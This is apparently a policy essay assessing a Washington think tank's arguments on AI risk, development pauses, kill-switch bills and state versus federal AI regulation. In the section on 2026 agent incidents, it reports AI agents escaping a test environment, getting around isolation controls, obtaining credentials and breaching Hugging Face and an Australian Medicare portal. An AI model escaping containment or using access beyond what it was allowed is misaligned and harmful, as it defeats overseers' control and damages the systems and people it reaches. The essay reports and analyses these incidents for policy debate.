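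He then cited earlier fears that had not come true. Engineers imagined "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating machines that would consume the world, and some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Neither case is much evidence about AI. The fear of grey goo is untested because nobody has built the machines. Physicists had evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years, but AI developers have no comparable natural experiment. And because no one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, all the recorded ones would be false alarms even if the technologies had been very dangerous.

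### What AI agents did in 2026

Castro acknowledged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly, but he said this occurred "in controlled environments". Two days later, his colleague David Kertai opened the Center's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* by describing "rogue" agents that had hacked outside systems.

Kertai's description was the accurate one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kertai, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and obtained credentials. They entered Hugging Face's systems on July 16, and OpenAI did not publicly connect the intrusion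 to its models until four days later.

By August, Meta and Anthropic had also reported incidents of models going rogue, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach for about three months. Castro could not have known about every case when he wrote, but the Hugging Face break-in was two months old by then.

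These incidents support the middle steps of his chain, because agents gained access that nobody had given them and people were slow to notice or explain it. They are much weaker evidence for the other steps. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face intrusion, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and nothing suggests that any agent wanted to harm humanity. Still, the incidents contradict ITIF (2025), which had called AI systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" in December.

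Castro also argued that the technology was less mature than some extinction scenarios assume. Self-driving cars still operate only under defined conditions, household robots remain limited, and AI struggles with open-ended tasks in the real world. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, published measurements in November 2026 that suggest otherwise for work done on a computer. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

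METR mostly tested software tasks, many with easily checked answers, so its results don't refute what Castro wrote about robots and cars. But an agent can break into a computer network without a physical body, and models are improving fastest at software. Castro added that the limitations he listed do not make superintelligence impossible or distant, a much less dismissive view than Atkinson's sandwich remark or Moschella's "if ever". The Center once opposed slowing down on the grounds that AI was too weak to be dangerous, but it now argues that the danger is unproven.

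Castro's most original point was that progress itself may make AI safer. More capable models could recognize dangerous requests, find security flaws before criminals do, and help researchers understand how other models work. This is plausible, and it would mean that a long pause delays those benefits. But safety researchers could keep using existing models during a pause on building stronger ones. Whether progress makes AI safer overall depends on whether safety work advances faster than the capabilities it has to control. Castro wrote that the evidence does not show that growing capability "inevitably" makes AI harder to control, but advocates of a slowdown need to show only that this is likely.

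### Should governments be able to switch AI off?

In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A similar Senate bill failed in September, and California's governor ordered officials to study the idea. According to Kertai, these proposals would require developers to maintain a way to slow or shut down their systems, and the government could order them to use it in an emergency.

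Kertai objected that hackers would try to seize such a mechanism or send false shutdown orders. He added that companies can already stop their own services, and that a narrower step, such as canceling an agent's credentials, is often better. A developer may be unable to shut down an open-weight model that other people are running. He also worried about customers abroad. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, which he thought taught foreign users that Washington could cut them off without warning.

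The security argument is weaker than it looks. If companies can already shut down their services, hackers can already target that ability, and the proposals would mainly add a new channel for government orders. They would also cover companies that could stop their systems but don't want to lose the revenue. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that the government can cut off access without a special law, so a law might make that power more predictable by specifying when officials may use it.

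Kertai was more convincing about the limits of a shutdown. Officials first have to know which system is responsible, and in the Hugging Face case the public waited four days to find out. Stopping the models would not have secured the accounts and servers they had already reached. Kertai sensibly concluded that shutdown is one tool among several. But his reasoning is also a problem for the Center's innovation principle, which relies on correcting harm after it appears. If a system is hard to stop once it has escaped, there is a stronger case for taking more time before building or releasing it.

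### The case for slowing down

People who want to slow AI development differ greatly in how much they ask for. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted a six-month pause because, they said, developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

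Amodei shares some of the Center's distaste for doom-mongering. In January 2026, he criticized earlier warnings for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", much as Omaar had, but also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, McKay (2026) judged that none of the three steps in his plan, which include letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, would slow development much on its own.

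*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that definition might cover models already on sale.

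Castro's objections are strongest against this bill. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he said that it would sacrifice medical and scientific advances because of predictions about what AI might become, and that China would not stop just because the United States did. The sponsors have partly answered the point about China. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Nobody knows whether China would sign one or how others would check that it complied. But if the danger is real, an American lead would not remove it, because a system that its developers cannot control is a threat wherever they build it.

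The Center is much closer to Amodei than their argument over the word "slow" suggests. Castro wants governments and companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, contain and monitor them better, and study alignment. The Center has backed a federal AI safety institute, and in October 2026 Castro argued that antitrust law should let companies develop safety standards together. Some people who study AI governance also think safety need not slow development much. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can reduce the risks "without meaningfully impacting innovation".

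Testing will still sometimes cause delay, because a company may find a dangerous capability before it has a safeguard. In August 2026, OpenAI chose to slow the release of its latest model, Astra. A company that slows down alone falls behind competitors that don't, so Castro's own program may depend on the coordinated pacing that Amodei wants.

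## Which AI rules does the Center oppose and support in the United States?

The Center opposes most state laws on how companies build AI and wants Congress to override them. It would rather have regulators enforce existing laws against harmful uses and have the federal government fund research and develop standards. The federal government has moved toward several of these positions since 2025, but there is little evidence that the Center caused the shift.

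### Holding the operator responsible

The Center proposed an alternative to new AI laws that it called algorithmic accountability. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) argued that regulators should hold an algorithm's operator responsible for its results. The operator is whoever uses the algorithm, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. A developer who only publishes the algorithm would not be responsible. New and Castro reasoned that a biased algorithm harms nobody until someone uses it, and that operators who faced penalties would demand better products from developers.

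The Center opposed laws that would make companies publish their source code or explain every automated decision, partly because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. It also opposed a single regulator for all algorithms. But it did not want to leave everything to industry, because an organization that uses an algorithm may suffer little from its mistakes, as when a court uses a biased parole algorithm.

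Under the Center's framework, an operator has to show that it can check whether its algorithm is working as intended and can find and correct harmful results. It can choose its own methods, such as impact assessments, error analysis and tests for bias. A bank might also send a suspicious payment to a human reviewer when its software is only 80 percent confident of fraud.

A regulator steps in when an operator has broken an existing law and caused significant harm. Missing or careless controls increase the penalty. If the operator had good controls and acted in good faith, the regulator weighs the harm against the algorithm's benefits and may impose no penalty.

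Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year, half from each of two equally qualified groups. Its screening tool passes 20 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other, so 250 fewer people from the second group get interviews. An employer that compared the two rates every month and fixed the gap quickly might escape a penalty, while one that never checked would face a heavy penalty if somebody found out.

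The framework's main weakness is that a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the two pass rates. New and Castro recognized this problem in another example, a job board whose advertising favors one race because it uses zip codes, and admitted that even the operator might not notice. Yet they predicted that nobody would buy biased hiring software once a customer had shared the evidence, which assumes that some customer looks for bias and reports it.

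Companies can also save money by not testing. If testing costs $50,000 a year, the penalty for not testing is $500,000 and the yearly chance of getting caught is 5 percent, the expected penalty is only $25,000 a year. A vendor that sells the tool to hundreds of employers may be the only company with enough data to detect the bias, but the framework does not require it to look. Enforcement may also weaken for political reasons. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results alone.

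*Whither Algorithmic Accountability* (Stapp, 2018), a favorable review from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, called for regulators and industry to consider good practices before any harm occurred. It also suggested that important decisions by complex algorithms might justify mandatory checks.

The framework is even less useful when the harm is irreversible. If a terrorist uses an open-weight model to help make a biological weapon, the terrorist is the operator, and the threat of a later fine will not deter the attack. New and Castro accepted that some potential harms are serious enough to justify regulation, and gave self-driving cars as an example. But recent laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, put duties on developers, whom the 2018 framework mostly left alone.

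### Why the Center opposed SB 1047

California came close to passing such a law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold for computing power. The Carnegie Endowment explained that, before training and releasing a model, developers would have had to take precautions against disasters such as biological attacks or the sabotage of critical infrastructure.

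Omaar criticized the bill's first draft in ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024). The draft would have let developers avoid the heaviest duties by certifying, before training and under penalty of perjury, that a model would not be dangerous. She objected that nobody could reliably predict an untrained model's capabilities. Developers who could not certify a model would have needed a way to shut down every copy and derivative of it, including open-weight copies on other people's computers.

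These were good objections, and lawmakers fixed much of the problem. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* reports that the amended bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It also let the state attorney general sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened, which brought the bill closer to the Center's principle of regulating demonstrated harms. The bill still required yearly outside audits, and ITIF still opposed it.

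Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom’s Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Castro said the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation". He approved of the narrower deepfake laws Newsom had just signed, but not of the governor's remark that a California-only approach might be warranted. Castro wanted Congress to block future state laws of this kind.

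Newsom's reasons for the veto resembled the Center's objections. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. But the veto is weak evidence of the Center's influence, because much more powerful opponents had made similar arguments. Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among them, and Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* adds Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker.

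### A good law in the wrong place?

A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk.

Omaar (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, liked much of the law. She called incident reporting "vital" and preferred published frameworks to the audits in SB 1047. She objected to the $500 million revenue threshold for the law's main duties because a company's size doesn't determine its risk. Still, she thought a federal law with these provisions could have been a net improvement.

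Her main objection was that California had passed it. She wrote that state action on AI safety "creates fragmentation that harms innovation by definition", so no state law on AI safety could meet her standard, however well designed. Her argument also doesn't show how much fragmentation there is or how much it harms innovation.

Other critics thought the law too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Not all supporters of free markets agreed with Omaar. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* said the law left room for experimentation.

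### Do state laws form a costly patchwork?

The Center supports preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Castro (2025) compared AI to bicycles. States may require cyclists to wear helmets, he wrote, but they don't regulate how manufacturers design bicycles. He argued that 50 sets of rules would hurt small developers most, because Google and Meta can afford hundreds of lawyers. States would keep their general laws against fraud and discrimination.

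However, states sometimes regulate product design. California wrote its own flammability standard for upholstered furniture, and Congress made it the national standard in 2020.

The problem is also smaller than the number of state bills suggests. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025. Only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills, while 320 concerned deepfakes. Many bills also never become law.

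The frontier laws largely exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Omaar predicted that other states would copy California's idea "but not clone the details". But Maldonado reports in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that New York amended its law to use California's language for the key definition, and that Illinois matched it.

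New York's reporting deadline is usually much shorter than California's, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company can probably comply everywhere by following the strictest version of each rule. The added cost is likely small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

Castro's argument is stronger for laws on the use of AI, such as those covering automated decisions about jobs or loans. These laws can apply to small businesses, and Maldonado lists separate rules in Colorado, Illinois and California. Yet they focus on how people use a system, as the Center's 2018 framework recommends. Castro says states may regulate uses, and gives schools and police as examples, but he opposed California's SB 7, a 2025 bill to restrict how employers use AI.

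The Center also makes exceptions for state laws it likes. In September 2025, it called Montana's Right to Compute Act, which makes it harder for governments to restrict AI, "a strong model" (Center for Data Innovation, 2025). The Montana law also adds to the differences among state laws, so the Center appears to object more to restrictions than to those differences.

### Would preemption make Congress act?

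State officials say they are filling a gap in federal policy. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes Newsom offering the law as a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". Castro replied that Congress would not act as long as advocates could go to a friendly state legislature instead. He thought preemption would force everyone to negotiate.

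Removing state laws first could just as easily make federal rules less likely, because companies that preferred no rules would have less reason to accept federal ones. Omaar recommended a law that would replace state rules with federal duties at the same time, which would avoid this problem.

Later events also count against her fear that California's law would make a national compromise harder. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the legal blog WLF (2026). The act would create a national framework and preempt state laws, WLF reports. Maldonado notes that its definition of a frontier model matches California's. The draft is not law, but legislators from both parties could start from California's language.

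In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It directs the Commerce Department to specify when states with restrictive AI laws may lose certain federal broadband money. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order also directs presidential advisers to draft a broad preemption law, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. Broadband money gives Washington leverage over states, but lasting preemption would still need a vote in Congress, and the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025.

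### Which models count as frontier models?

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Maldonado argues that this number has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first to reach it in 2025. The research group Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

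The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a threshold based on computing power used in training does not count this. The Carnegie Endowment cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below California's threshold although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

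Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal AI standards center to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Her argument is strongest for the models that current laws fail to cover. Having 200 models above the threshold matters less than it seems, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

A capability test also has a drawback, because some precautions need to begin before there is a finished model to test. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, so lawmakers could use both measures, as the EU does. It presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer show that the model is less capable than the leading ones. Frequent updates are also a good argument for a federal definition, since several state legislatures would be unlikely to make the same change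 at the same time.

### What the Center wants government to do

The Center has long preferred national standards to state mandates. In 2024, Omaar praised the federal AI Safety Institute and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework that helps companies identify, measure and manage AI risks. The institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (November 2026), Castro asks Congress to support CAISSI and spend more on safety research.

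Castro also wants faster adoption of AI in health care, education and transportation. In 2020, Omaar called for giving researchers more access to government-funded supercomputers. New and Castro opposed broad mandates for companies but thought it reasonable to require public agencies to assess algorithms before using them for important decisions, such as who receives benefits.

The Center favors open-weight models, which let researchers and small companies build on work they could not afford to do themselves. In September 2026, ITIF urged the EU to remove regulatory and procurement barriers to open models. This policy would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it fits poorly with the Center's preference for correcting harms after they occur.

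Some of its proposals would add rules. In August 2026, after the government temporarily shut down two Anthropic models, ITIF asked Congress to define when officials may restrict access to a frontier model. It also supports a bill against the large-scale copying of American models through distillation, if lawmakers narrow it to protect legitimate research.

Castro's call for antitrust law to allow shared safety standards addresses a problem that others have noticed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage AI companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only models already on the market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*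 (2026) asked the agencies to restore safe harbors, which tell companies in advance what kinds of cooperation are acceptable. Any safe harbor for AI safety would need limits, or the largest companies could agree on standards that mainly keep out competitors.

On other subjects, the Center usually opposes broad restrictions and accepts narrower ones:

- **Facial recognition:** It opposes bans and prefers accuracy testing and rules for police use.
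- **Copyright:** It thinks developers should be free to train models on works they have accessed lawfully, and that the law should target outputs that copy those works.
- **Labels and deepfakes:** It opposes mandatory labels on AI-generated content, which dishonest users can ignore, but supports laws against specific harmful deepfakes.
- **Energy:** It opposed a proposed national moratorium on data centers in March 2026, though Castro wants their operators to pay a fair share of electricity costs.

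### Has the Center influenced American policy?

The Center called for preemption in February 2024, nearly two years before Trump's order. But many larger organizations also wanted preemption, and opponents of state regulation often argue that it creates a patchwork of laws. Londono (2026) makes this argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The agreement between the Center and the White House is therefore little evidence that either persuaded the other.

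The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* does not name the measure being supported, but its entries suggest the 2025 attempt to restrict state AI laws. The 41 entries include Google, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Neither ITIF nor the Center is on the list, though the similarly abbreviated Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is. ITIF's absence does not mean that it opposed the measure.

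Castro has access to policymakers. He has testified before Congress on AI, privacy and cybersecurity, and ITIF credits him with "a key role" in advancing the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in 2019 and requires federal agencies to publish more of their data in usable forms. That is the most specific legislative success ITIF claims for him, but it concerns open data rather than AI regulation.

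Proposals that set the Center apart from its allies are a better test of its influence, and lawmakers mostly did not adopt the ones on frontier models. In October 2025, Omaar asked for capability-based criteria and no revenue threshold. New York then adopted California's language, and Illinois and the House draft used the same computing threshold. The 2018 framework focused on operators, while all three state laws regulate developers. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) cited that framework in comments to the Federal Trade Commission, which shows only that it tried to persuade the agency.

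The White House moved closer to the Center's position in March 2026, when it published a nonbinding framework for Congress. According to *AI Preemption*, an online tracker, the framework covers seven areas: child protection, infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce development and preemption. The Center has made proposals on most of these subjects. It also wants the government to support safety research and model testing, which the seven headings don't include.

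By November, Castro was worried about a different alliance, between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans. He wrote that Congress could follow them toward pauses, data center moratoriums and heavy taxes on AI companies, or follow moderates in both parties toward research, adoption and "sensible safeguards". The division is less clear than he suggests. He puts "expansive" model safety rules on the restrictive side, but Omaar had said that incident reports, whistleblower protections and published safety plans could be worthwhile in a federal law, and a moderate coalition could pass those too.
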